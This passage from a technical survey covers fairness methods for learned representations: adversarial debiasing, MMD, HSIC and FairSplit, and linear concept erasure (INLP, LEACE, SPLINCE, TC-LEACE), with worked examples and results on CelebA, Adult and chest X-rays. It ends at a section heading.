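The right outcome is c = 0, where the representation contains no information about sex. But c² + w² grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step, so c and w circle around zero and drift slowly away from it. When high numbers mean "man", the adversary learns that rule. The encoder's updates then push c down until high numbers mean "woman", which makes the adversary's predictions wrong but leaves the information about sex in the representation. The adversary then learns the new rule, and the cycle starts again.

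Real networks are more complicated, but the encoder and adversary are just as hard to balance. Edwards and Storkey point out that the encoder gets very weak gradients if the adversary is too good and uninformative ones if it is too poor. They found that it sometimes helped to pause training the adversary when its accuracy rose above, say, 90%, and to pause training the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below 60%. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) damps the interaction between the networks and builds up the encoder in stages. It reports that this hides the sensitive attribute and reconstructs the input better than the existing method does, but the encoder keeps growing during training.

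According to Feng and colleagues, Beutel and colleagues found that Edwards and Storkey's method can be unstable when one group is much larger than the other. In *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025), Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues still describe adversarial methods as often unstable and sensitive to their settings.

### Why beating one adversary proves little

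LAFTR's guarantee depends on the score of the best possible adversary. The adversary used in training is a single network of limited size, usually a few updates behind the encoder, and it can score far lower than a better one would.

Suppose the representation has two numbers, each either +1 or −1. In group A they always have the same sign, and in group B they always have opposite signs. All four combinations are equally common, so either number alone is +1 for half the people in each group. A linear adversary trained on log loss, the usual penalty for predicted probabilities, therefore ends up giving everyone the same prediction, and an encoder trained against it could stop at this representation. But multiplying the two numbers still identifies everyone's group perfectly.

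*Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* makes the same objection in terms of the mutual information between the representation and the group. The adversary's performance gives a lower bound on that quantity, but a method meant to reduce it should minimize an upper bound. With a restricted adversary, the gap between the lower bound and the true value can be arbitrarily large. Stronger classifiers have recovered the attribute from several adversarially trained representations, so tests for leakage shouldn't rely on the training adversary.

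Feng and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by replacing the adversary with a critic that estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the representations in one group would have to move for their distribution to match the other group's. They correctly argue that if this distance is zero, no classifier can beat random guessing. But they used a linear critic for simplicity, and the largest gap a linear critic can find is the distance between the two groups' averages. In the example with two signs, both numbers average zero in both groups, so this critic would also miss the difference.

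### Comparing the groups directly: the variational fair autoencoder

A formula that measures the dependence between the representation and the sensitive attribute can replace the adversary. Training then minimizes a single loss, without a second network to balance against the encoder.

*The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015) starts from a variational autoencoder, a network that maps each input to a probability distribution over representations and learns to reconstruct the input from a sample of that distribution. Its decoder also receives the sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex, so the encoder doesn't need to store it for reconstruction. Another term in the loss discourages the encoder from storing unnecessary information.

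This isn't enough when the target label is correlated with the attribute, because information that predicts the label then brings some information about the group with it. The paper therefore adds a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = ‖average of ψ(z) in group A − average of ψ(z) in group B‖²

Here z is a person's representation and ψ is a list of quantities computed from it. The choice of ψ determines which differences MMD can detect. Suppose the representation is one number that takes the values −1 and 1 equally often in group A, and −3 and 3 equally often in group B. If ψ(z) is just z, both groups average zero and the penalty is zero. If ψ(z) also contains z², the averages of z² are 1 and 9 and the penalty is 64.

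A kernel k(z, z′), which measures how similar two representations are, makes it possible to use infinitely many such quantities without computing any of them. *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder* (2018) gives the result:

MMD = average k within group A + average k within group B − 2 × average k between the groups

With a Gaussian kernel, k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²), the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. But training estimates it from small batches, and the bandwidth σ sets how close two people's representations must be to count as similar. If σ is much too large or much too small, MMD can barely detect real differences between the distributions.

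When the method appeared, Edwards and Storkey thought it was unclear when to prefer MMD to an adversary. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) describes similar later work that found adversarial training unnecessary and sometimes counterproductive.

Sinigaglia and colleagues make the groups' representations look alike by pushing each group toward the same standard normal distribution, rather than by comparing the groups with each other. To measure how far a group is from that distribution, they pick random vectors t and average exp(i t·z) over the group's representations z. They then compare this average, the group's characteristic function, with the known value for a standard normal distribution, exp(−‖t‖²/2). The differences are summed over groups, so each additional group adds one term. They report fairness and accuracy at least as good as those of existing methods,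 and their encoder doesn't need the sensitive attribute when it is in use.

### Limiting mutual information

A bound on mutual information covers all classifiers at once. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* proves that keeping the mutual information I(Z; S) between representation and group small limits the parity gap of any decision rule that uses only Z. A simple version follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. If the two groups make up shares p and q of the population, and I is in natural units, then

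parity gap ≤ √( I(Z; S) / 2pq )

With two groups of equal size and I = 0.005, no classifier can have a parity gap above 10 points. If the groups make up 95% and 5% of the data, the same value of I allows a gap of up to 23 points, so the limit on I must be much stricter when one group is small.

The hard part is estimating I(Z; S). The paper splits it into two quantities that are easier to bound:

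I(Z; S) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | S)

The first term on the right side, I(Z; X), is what the representation retains about the input X. Comparing the distribution of each person's representations with a fixed normal distribution gives an upper bound on this term. The second term, I(Z; X | S), is what the representation retains about a person beyond their group. A network is trained to match each representation to the right person among several from the same group, and its accuracy gives a lower bound on this term. Subtracting the lower bound from the upper bound gives an upper bound on what the representation retains about the group. Minimizing an upper bound is safe because the true value can't be higher, but a loose bound can make the encoder discard more than it has to.

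The paper also changes the prediction term so that it rewards only what the representation adds about the label once the group is known. If the label and the group are correlated, rewarding all information about the label partly rewards information about the group, and the two halves of the loss conflict. The experiments include a patient dataset with nine age groups, which LAFTR can't handle because its adversary assumes only two groups.

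### The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) looks at every pair of people in a batch and asks whether people with similar representations also tend to belong to the same group. For n people,

HSIC = trace(K H L H) / (n − 1)²

K is a matrix of similarities between people's representations, usually computed with a Gaussian kernel. L is a matrix with 1 for each pair of people in the same group and 0 for every other pair. H is the identity matrix minus 1/n in every entry. Multiplying by H subtracts the averages, and the trace adds up the products of matching entries.

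Suppose four people, two from each group, have representations that fall into two well-separated pairs. HSIC is 4/9 if each pair comes from a single group. It is zero if each pair has one person from each group, because knowing which pair someone is in then doesn't help predict their group. With a Gaussian kernel, the true HSIC is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent.

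For two groups, HSIC equals MMD multiplied by a constant that depends on the groups' sizes. HSIC has the practical advantage that the same formula works for any number of groups.

### FairSplit

FairSplit, which Shkabrii and colleagues released in October 2026, combines an HSIC penalty with a learned mask b that assigns each dimension of the embedding to either a fair part or a sensitive part. The classifier uses only the fair part. The sensitive part is meant to hold information about sex that the encoder might otherwise put in the classifier's input.

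The loss has three components:

- The prediction loss, computed from the fair part only.
- A compression loss, which pulls people with the same label together in the fair part and people from the same group together in the sensitive part.
- ρ_f × HSIC(fair part, S) − ρ_s × HSIC(sensitive part, S), which lowers the dependence on the group in the fair part and raises it in the sensitive part.

The mask consists of zeros and ones, so gradient steps can't adjust it. Training therefore alternates:

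1. Compute the embeddings for a batch, and update running averages of the embedding for each label and each group.
2. With the mask fixed, take one gradient step on the encoder and classifier.
3. With the encoder fixed, compute for each dimension j

   b_j = V_group / (V_label + V_group)

   where V_label is the variance among people with the same label and V_group is the variance among people in the same group.
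4. Smooth b_j over many batches and round it to 0 or 1.

If a dimension barely varies among people with the same label but varies widely within each group, it mostly carries information about the label. With V_label = 20 and V_group = 80, b_j is 0.8 and the dimension joins the fair part. With the values reversed, it joins the sensitive part. The formula only compares the two values, so a dimension with a lot of information about the label and slightly less about sex still counts as fair. The HSIC penalty is meant to remove the information about sex that remains in the fair part.

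This procedure also alternates, but its steps don't undo each other's aims as they do in adversarial training. For the first 50 of the 150 steps, the model trains on the prediction loss alone, because the researchers found that all the fairness methods worked better on a classifier that had already learned the task. They gave the competing methods the same warm-up.

### The bound on the parity gap

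Shkabrii and colleagues prove that if the classifier is linear,

gap in average outputs ≤ c × B × √(K × d) × √HSIC(fair part, S)

Here K is the number of classes, d is the number of dimensions in the fair part, and B is the largest weight in the classifier. The factor c depends on the groups' sizes and is at most √2 divided by the share of the smallest group. For this theorem, HSIC uses a linear kernel.

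In the proof, a large difference between two groups' average outputs implies a large covariance between the outputs and group membership. Because the outputs are weighted sums of the fair part, their covariance with group membership is at most the fair part's covariance multiplied by a factor that measures the overall size of the weights. With K × d weights, none larger than B, that factor is at most B√(K × d).

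The "gap" here is the difference between the groups' average raw scores, which can be zero even when their acceptance rates differ. Suppose the model accepts anyone who scores above zero. Group A has scores of −1, −1, −1 and 3, and group B has 1, 1, 1 and −3. Both averages are zero, but the model accepts one person in four from group A and three in four from group B. In trained models, the bound was 2.0 times the actual score gap on Adult and 2.4 times on CelebA. On COMPAS, where the researchers divided people into four groups by sex and age and the smallest had 5% of the people, it was 14.3 times the gap. The theorem is a reasonable explanation of why the method works, but the bound does not guarantee demographic parity.

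### What FairSplit achieved

For each method, the researchers chose the settings with the smallest parity gap among those that kept at least 95% of ordinary training's average precision on validation data. The table shows averages over five runs. The target label is "attractive" for CelebA and high income for Adult, and sex is the sensitive attribute in both. The last column gives the largest difference in acceptance rates at any cutoff, whereas the parity gap uses a cutoff of 0.5.

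| Method and what it penalizes | CelebA: parity gap | CelebA: average precision | Adult: parity gap | Adult: average precision | Adult: gap at worst cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.8 | 84.5 | 19.4 | 76.7 | 36.6 |
| AdvDebias: an adversary's success | 45.9 | 84.9 | 6.1 | 72.8 | 16.7 |
| FairMixup: uneven predictions on blends of the groups' data | 37.2 | 83.1 | 1.1 | 72.9 | 17.2 |
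| MMD-B-Fair: a statistical test between the groups | 37.1 | 80.4 | 3.7 | 73.1 | 15.0 |
| DRAlign: group differences inside the network | 31.7 | 80.3 | 0.7 | 73.6 | 19.8 |
| PRemover: mutual information with the group | 25.1 | 80.6 | 3.6 | 74.5 | 19.1 |
| HSIC(Y, S): HSIC between predictions and group | 23.9 | 81.3 | 1.9 | 73.0 | 11.2 |
| DiffMCDP: the gap at the worst cutoff | 20.4 | 80.6 | 3.0 | 73.6 | 11.0 |
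| FairSplit: HSIC between fair part and group | 18.3 | 80.4 | 1.0 | 72.9 | 19.8 |

FairSplit has the smallest parity gap on CelebA, about 2 points below DiffMCDP's, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs. On Adult, DRAlign has a slightly smaller gap and better average precision.

The selection rule largely determines the losses in average precision. The lowest average precision it allowed, 95% of ordinary training's, was 80.3 on CelebA and 72.9 on Adult, and FairSplit scored almost exactly that on both. A project that can accept only a 1% loss would have to choose other settings and would get a larger parity gap.

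On Adult, the small parity gap also depends on the cutoff. At the worst cutoff, acceptance rates still differ by 19.8 points, as much as the base rates do, while HSIC(Y, S) and DiffMCDP have much smaller gaps. Shkabrii and colleagues explain that the predicted scores on Adult cluster in a narrow range below 0.5, where small differences between runs have a large effect on this measure. If so, a cutoff of 0.5 accepts few people, and a model that accepts few people has small gaps almost automatically. FairSplit's equalized odds gap on Adult may be small for the same reason. It is 8.3 points, compared with 18.2 for ordinary training and 25 to 38 for the other fair methods. With gaps this small, the limit of Matsui Smola and Smola implies that the model's true-positive rate is at most about 46 points above its false-positive rate. Anyone who plans to use a different cutoff would need to measure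 the gap there.

AdvDebias, the adversarial baseline, did little on CelebA. On Adult, its parity gap averaged 6.1 points with a standard deviation of 5.7, so some runs were much fairer than others with identical settings. When the researchers cut one sex to 5% of the CelebA training data, AdvDebias had a gap of 52.3, close to the 54.0 of ordinary training, while FairSplit's was 18.2. They did not adjust any method's settings for the new data, which may have hurt AdvDebias more than the others. These experiments also did not test LAFTR. According to Madras and colleagues, the adversary in the method behind AdvDebias receives only the classifier's output, which makes it weaker than an adversary that receives the whole representation.

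FairSplit also works with more than two groups. On a task that sorted faces into three age bands, with three racial groups, the largest parity gap between any two groups fell from 27.9 to 12.6 points. F1, which combines precision and the true-positive rate, fell from 73.8 to 70.4. On COMPAS, which has four groups, the gap fell from 35.2 to 16.8 points and average precision fell from 69.1 to 66.8.

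### Which parts of FairSplit matter

Shkabrii and colleagues rebuilt the method on CelebA one component at a time.

| Version | Parity gap | Average precision | Dimensions the classifier uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.8 | 84.5 | 512 |
| HSIC penalty on the whole embedding | 26.6 | 80.7 | 512 |
| With the mask, but no losses on the sensitive part | 22.2 | 80.1 | 391 |
| Full FairSplit | 18.3 | 80.4 | 334 |

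The plain HSIC penalty accounts for 26.2 of the 34.5 points removed, or about three quarters. The mask and the sensitive part account for the rest and barely lower average precision any further. Without the HSIC penalty on the fair part, the method fails. The gap averaged 51.7 points, the fair part shrank to 25 dimensions, and one run in five gave everyone the same prediction.

The results are sensitive to the choice of kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, bandwidths from 2 to 10 gave parity gaps between 18.3 and 24.7 points. A Laplacian kernel at the same penalty weight gave a gap of 35.4 points and lowered average precision to 78.1.

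### Missing and wrong group labels

All of these methods need people's group labels during training, and in real records those labels are often missing or wrong. Shkabrii and colleagues deleted or flipped some of the sex labels in CelebA's training data without changing any settings.

| Sex labels affected | Parity gap, labels missing | Parity gap, labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 18.3 |
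| 10% | 21.8 | 28.3 |
| 30% | 28.0 | 53.1 |
| 50% | 36.7 | 54.0 |

With 30% of the labels missing, FairSplit still removes most of the gap that it removes with complete labels, but it removes none of the gap when 30% of the labels are wrong.

Errors in the group labels may do so much damage because they weaken the penalty. If a random share p of the labels is wrong, the covariance between the embedding and the recorded group is multiplied by 1 − 2p. HSIC depends on the square of the covariance, so a 10% error rate reduces the penalty to about 64% of its value with correct labels, and a 30% error rate reduces it to about 16%. A larger penalty weight might recover some of the lost fairness, but the experiment did not test this.

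This matters for organizations that infer race from surnames and addresses, as the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has done. They would probably do better to leave uncertain cases blank than to fill in a best guess. Errors in these inferences are not random, though, so the effect could be smaller or larger than in the table.

### Choosing a design

LAFTR does not work with more than two groups, and neither do five of the seven existing methods compared with FairSplit. HSIC, mutual-information bounds and the characteristic-function penalty handle several groups without modification. For two groups, the choice of method depends more on the fairness standard and the available labels.

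If the standard is demographic parity, the fairness loss doesn't use target labels, so, as Edwards and Storkey point out, people whose outcomes are unknown can still contribute to training. For example, a bank knows who repaid only among the people it lent to, but it could include rejected applicants in the fairness loss. FairSplit's HSIC penalty doesn't need target labels either, though its mask does. Equalized odds requires target labels in any design. LAFTR has a version for equalized odds, supported by a proof. One can also compute HSIC separately among people with the same label, as U-FaTE does with its own measure of dependence.

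For most projects, a plain HSIC penalty on the whole embedding is probably the best starting point. It needs no second network and delivered most of FairSplit's improvement on CelebA, and a team can add the mask later if the remaining gap is too large. Training time hardly affects the choice, because FairSplit took only 17% to 22% longer than ordinary training and AdvDebias took about the same time. An adversary is worth trying if the team is willing to tune it, but a single good run is weak evidence when the parity gap varies as much as it did on Adult. A sensible minimum is five runs with different random seeds, reporting the spread as well as the average.

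A team that plans to release a FairSplit representation must withhold the sensitive part, which predicts sex as well as the full embedding does. Even then, a nonlinear probe can recover sex from the fair part.

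## Removing an attribute from finished embeddings with linear edits

The methods described so far all train the encoder, which a team often can't do. The team may have downloaded the encoder or have only the embeddings. Concept erasure instead edits the finished embeddings so that a probe can no longer recover a chosen attribute from them.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that medical centers increasingly share embeddings of images instead of the images, because embeddings take up less space and training further models on them takes less compute. A hospital can edit each embedding to remove an attribute before releasing it. Word embeddings also suit this approach because they exist before anyone has chosen a task, so there is no prediction loss to weigh against a fairness loss.

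The linear edits in this section multiply each embedding by a fixed matrix and add a constant. All but one need group labels only for fitting, so they can then be applied to embeddings of people whose group is unknown.

### One gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, worked with the word2vec embeddings trained on Google News, which describe each word by 300 numbers. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". It also gives roughly the same result as subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer". Their method removes the second kind of association and keeps the first:

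1. Take ten pairs such as "she" and "he", subtract one word from the other, and find the single direction g that accounts for most of the variation in the ten differences.
2. Neutralize every word that should have no gender, such as "nurse", by subtracting its component along g. The word w becomes w − (w·g)g, rescaled to length 1.
3. Equalize pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", so that the two words differ only along g. A neutral word such as "babysit" is then equally close to both.

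If g is (1, 0), for example, neutralizing moves a word at (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8), and rescaling moves it to (0, 1).

The third step can remove useful distinctions, such as the one between "to grandfather a regulation", which is an English phrase, and "to grandmother a regulation", which is not. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore also offer a softer version that preserves more of the original embedding.

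The bigger weakness is that a person picks the word pairs, and gender affects embeddings in ways people don't think of. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed ten hand-picked directions from GloVe, another set of word embeddings. A linear classifier could still tell which words had leaned male and which had leaned female 80.7% of the time. When they instead removed ten directions learned from data, its accuracy was 54.4%. Other researchers had already shown that neutralizing mostly hides the bias.

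### Iterative nullspace projection

The learned directions came from iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method that Ravfogel and colleagues proposed:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the embeddings. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Remove each embedding's component along w, by replacing z with z − (w·z / w·w)w. This classifier now gives everyone the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited embeddings, and repeat until no linear classifier beats guessing the larger group.

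The repetition is necessary because the information can be spread across many directions. On the GloVe embeddings, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85%.

Ravfogel and colleagues also applied INLP to Bias in Bios, using embeddings from the language model BERT. They trained 300 classifiers in succession. The root-mean-square gap in true-positive rates between men and women across 28 professions fell from 18.4 to 9.5 points. Accuracy at predicting the profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

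In a second experiment, they predicted whether tweets were happy or sad while hiding whether the writer used African American English. When both kinds of writer were equally common among the happy tweets, hiding this lowered accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, it lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%. Removing an attribute lowers accuracy more when the attribute is strongly associated with the label.

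INLP also removes more than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaced the 35 rounds with a single step, mean projection, which removes the component along the difference between the two groups' average embeddings. Linear classifiers then predicted the attribute about as badly as after INLP, and the nearest neighbors of randomly chosen words changed less. INLP still scored better on a standard test of stereotyped word associations.

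### Why equal means are enough

*LEACE* (2023) explains why a single step can work. An embedding linearly guards an attribute if, for every convex loss (including squared error and log loss), no linear predictor of the attribute has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. The paper proves that linear guardedness holds exactly when every group has the same mean embedding.

Suppose first that both groups have the same mean embedding. A linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output at the group's mean embedding, so its average output is the same for both groups. With a convex loss, replacing each prediction with its group's average can't increase the loss. Since this replacement gives every example the same prediction, no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess.

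Now suppose that the means differ. Code the attribute S as 1 for group a and 0 for group b, and let p be the share of people in group a. The covariance between the embedding Z and the attribute is then

Cov(Z, S) = p(1 − p) × (mean of group a − mean of group b)

If the mean embeddings of the groups differ, the covariance between the embeddings and the attribute is not zero. A linear predictor can then beat one that gives everyone the same probability p, because moving the constant predictor's weights slightly in the direction of this covariance lowers the log loss.

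Linear guardedness ensures that no linear predictor of the group has a lower convex loss than a constant prediction, but a cutoff on a score can still reveal group membership. In the earlier example, where both groups' scores average zero but their acceptance rates differ, guessing "group B" for every score above zero is right 75% of the time.

### The LEACE formula

Many edits make the group means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the embeddings the least, measured by the average squared distance. With two groups, the edited embedding is

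z′ = z − c × [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)] / [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c]

Here μ is the average embedding, Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, and c is their covariance with the attribute. The general formula, which also covers attributes with more than two values, is

z′ = z − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (z − μ)

where P is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of Σ^(−1/2)c. In words, LEACE rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, finds the part that correlates with the attribute, scales that part back and subtracts it.

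Suppose each embedding has two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances 4 and 1. The two groups are equally common, and their means differ by 1.6 in both coordinates. The covariance with the attribute is therefore ½ × ½ × 1.6 = 0.4 in each coordinate, so c = (0.4, 0.4).

1. Dividing c by the variances gives Σ⁻¹c = (0.1, 0.4).
2. The denominator is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.2.
3. The part to remove is the matrix [[0.2, 0.8], [0.2, 0.8]] times the deviation from the mean.

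If a person's embedding deviates from the mean by (2, 1), the edit subtracts 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 from each coordinate, which leaves a deviation of (0.8, −0.2).

Relative to the overall mean, the group means lie at (0.8, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.8). The edit subtracts 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8 from each coordinate of the first mean, which moves it to (0, 0). The second mean also moves to (0, 0), so the two now coincide.

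Mean projection also makes the group means coincide, but it moves the person at (2, 1) to (0.5, −0.5). Its average squared change over everyone is 2.5, compared with 1.6 for LEACE. Both methods shift people along the diagonal on which the group means differ. The size of the shift depends less on the first coordinate in LEACE, because that coordinate varies a lot for reasons unrelated to the group.

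*LEACE* gives evidence that a smaller edit does less damage. The researchers erased information about parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from every layer of several language models. For LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE, and to 3.24 with a version of mean projection that handles several categories. In a separate test on BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions but left some of the part-of-speech information, whereas LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

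LEACE can also make embeddings longer, and at some layers they grew so long that the model broke down. The researchers fixed this by taking a weighted average of LEACE and the orthogonal edit. The average still equalizes the means because both edits do.

LEACE cut the combined gap in true-positive rates on Bias in Bios from 19.8 to 8.4 points, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the profession classifier to the edited embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 15.8 points, so most of the improvement in fairness disappeared. People who receive edited embeddings will probably train their own classifiers on them, so the figures after refitting are the relevant ones for a release.

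### Keeping the task signal

LEACE doesn't use the target label, so it can also weaken the signal for the task. SPLINCE, also known as SPLICE, adds a second condition. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, require the edit to leave the covariance between embedding and label exactly as it was:

Cov(Z′, S) = 0 and Cov(Z′, Y) = Cov(Z, Y)

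Of the edits that meet both conditions, SPLINCE moves the embeddings least. It exists only if the two original covariances point in different directions.

Suppose the embeddings in the two-dimensional example have covariance (0.6, 0.1) with a task label. LEACE changes this covariance to (0.4, −0.1), while SPLINCE leaves it unchanged. SPLINCE moves the person at (2, 1) to (1.2, 0.2) instead of to (0.8, −0.2), where LEACE puts them.

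Both edits keep the same information, despite SPLINCE's apparent improvement over LEACE. For a person at (z₁, z₂), LEACE returns (z₁ − z₂) × (0.8, −0.2), and SPLINCE returns (z₁ − z₂) × (1.2, 0.2). A classifier can make the same predictions from either version by rescaling its weights. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that retraining a linear classifier without regularization gives identical predictions after LEACE, SPLINCE or mean projection.

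SPLINCE can therefore help only when the classifier is regularized, which penalizes large weights, or is not retrained. Holstege and colleagues tested the first case on Bias in Bios by varying how strongly being a professor was associated with being male. As the association grew, SPLINCE became more accurate than LEACE on test data without the association. But on the chest X-rays that He and colleagues studied, the two methods differed by at most 0.009 in AUC for retrained linear models.

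The second case applies to language models, where retraining the last layer is often impractical. Holstege and colleagues wanted Llama models to choose between "he" and "she" based on a word's factual gender, as with "waiter" and "waitress", and not on stereotypes about jobs such as plumber. In Llama 3 8B, a one-point increase in a word's factual score multiplied the odds of "he" by 19.0. The multiplier fell to 7.7 after LEACE and 13.4 after SPLINCE, and both edits removed most of the effect of stereotypes. In two Llama 2 models, SPLINCE instead raised the factual multiplier, in one case from 15.7 to 24.3, so preserving a covariance evidently does not ensure that a model behaves as it did before. Holstege and colleagues also acknowledge that SPLINCE can distort embeddings and sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

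Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, transform embeddings to separate the task from the attribute before erasing the attribute. They use LEACE to measure how much erasing one concept makes another harder to predict, then train the transformation to reduce this interference. Applying it before existing erasure methods raised accuracy for the worst-served group by about 22 points on average, with similar leakage of the attribute.

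### The conflict between two kinds of hiding

He and colleagues (November 2026) show that a better eraser can't remove the underlying problem. Their main example is a hospital that releases embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, because a tube reveals past treatment. But doctors treat pneumothorax with chest tubes, so knowing the diagnosis makes it much easier to guess whether the patient has one.

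In their data, 88% of the images with a tube show pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, so the base-rate gap is 77 points. Someone who knows only the diagnosis can guess "tube" for everyone with pneumothorax. The AUC of that guess is

½ + ½ × base-rate gap = 0.886

He and colleagues call this imputation and permit it, since anyone authorized to learn the diagnosis can do it without the embedding. They are concerned with conditional leakage, which is what the embedding reveals about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

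LEACE hides the attribute across everyone, so every linear score must have the same average for people with and without a tube. Now suppose that a linear score is useful and has no conditional leakage in its averages. It averages g₁ for people with pneumothorax and g₀ for people without it, whether or not they have a tube. Then

average with a tube − average without a tube = base-rate gap × (g₁ − g₀)

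LEACE requires the left side to be zero. If the base-rate gap is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so the average score is the same for people with and without the diagnosis. An edit that equalizes the overall means must therefore either destroy the linear task signal or leave the attribute linearly readable among people with the same label (conditional leakage). SPLINCE also equalizes the overall means but preserves the task signal by design, so it always leaves conditional leakage when label and attribute are associated.

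The two-dimensional example shows both effects. Suppose 90% of group A and 10% of group B have a positive label. The first coordinate averages 1 for people with a positive label and −1 for the rest, regardless of group. The second averages 0.8 in group A and −0.8 in group B, regardless of label. The group means then differ by 1.6 in both coordinates, as before. LEACE leaves only the difference between each person's two coordinates.

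| | Average of first minus second coordinate (left by LEACE) | Average of first coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Positive label, group A | 0.2 | 1 |
| Positive label, group B | 1.8 | 1 |
| Negative label, group A | −1.8 | −1 |
| Negative label, group B | −0.2 | −1 |

In the middle column, both groups average zero overall, as LEACE guarantees. But among people with a positive label, group A averages 0.2 and group B averages 1.8, so anyone who knows the label can guess the group fairly well.

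The edit also makes the labels harder to predict. Most people with a positive label are in group A, and most people with a negative label are in group B. The edit shrinks the distance on the first coordinate between group A's positives and group B's negatives from 2 to 0.4. In general, if the score separates the labels equally well in both groups, LEACE multiplies this distance by 1 minus the base-rate gap.

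### Erasing within each label

The last column of the table separates the labels fully and contains no information about the group beyond what the label provides. Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), the method of He and colleagues, is designed to produce this result.

The covariance between the embedding and the attribute has three parts:

Cov(Z, S) = (1 − q)c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)

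Here q is the share of people with a positive label, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark people with negative and positive labels. For each group, c is the covariance between the embedding and the attribute, μ is the average embedding, and ρ is the share of people with the attribute. The last term is nonzero only because the label and the attribute are associated.

LEACE makes the total zero, so the parts have to cancel. TC-LEACE makes c₀ and c₁ zero and leaves the last part alone. It uses the general LEACE formula, except that P projects onto the directions Σ^(−1/2)c₀ and Σ^(−1/2)c₁. In the example, c₀ and c₁ both point along the second coordinate, so TC-LEACE deletes that coordinate and moves the person at (2, 1) to (2, 0).

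Fitting the edit requires both the label and the attribute for each person. Applying it requires neither, because everyone gets the same edit.

Ravfogel and colleagues had already noticed in 2020 that gender could be hidden across a whole dataset but still be detectable among the nurses in it. In their experiments on tweets and biographies, they therefore trained each INLP classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen class. TC-LEACE turns this idea into an exact formula.

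### Results on chest X-rays

He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand and embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. They fitted the edits on one set of patients, trained probes for the tube on a second set and tested them on a third. The table gives AUCs. The probes in the last two rows also received the true diagnosis.

| | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
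|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, all patients together | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Same, linear probe only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE lowered the linear model's AUC for pneumothorax by 0.176, while TC-LEACE lowered it by only 0.042. About three quarters of LEACE's loss came from comparisons between patients who differed in both diagnosis and tube status, as the theory predicts. The linear model's AUC for distinguishing patients with both pneumothorax and a tube from patients with neither fell from 0.95 to 0.61 after LEACE.

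TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on patients without a tube, with an AUC of 0.854 compared to 0.808. Detection arguably matters most for these patients, since a tube means that doctors have already found the problem.

The benefit for privacy is less clear. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube was about as easy to detect after TC-LEACE as after LEACE, and slightly easier for a linear probe. He and colleagues attribute this to the small number of patients with a tube but no pneumothorax, about 100, from which the method had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. When they fitted the edits on the same embeddings they released, linear probes scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE, as the theory predicts. A hospital releasing embeddings of new patients, however, would mainly gain accuracy from TC-LEACE.

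After either edit, a neural network can still detect the tube, and a recipient who uses a neural network to detect pneumothorax loses little accuracy. The choice between the two edits matters mostly for linear models.

One older edit subtracts each group's average embedding from the embeddings of its members. This made the leakage worse, raising a neural network's AUC for detecting the tube from 0.877 to 0.944 among patients with the same diagnosis. The edit requires knowing everyone's group, but *LEACE* recommends it when those labels are available because it changes the embeddings even less.

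For example, suppose the embedding is a single number, 1 for pneumothorax and 0 otherwise, so it reveals nothing beyond the diagnosis. The average is 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. Subtracting each group's average leaves pneumothorax patients at 0.12 if they have a tube and 0.89 if they don't, so the edit has added information about the tube to the embedding.

### Results on 85 pairs of facial attributes

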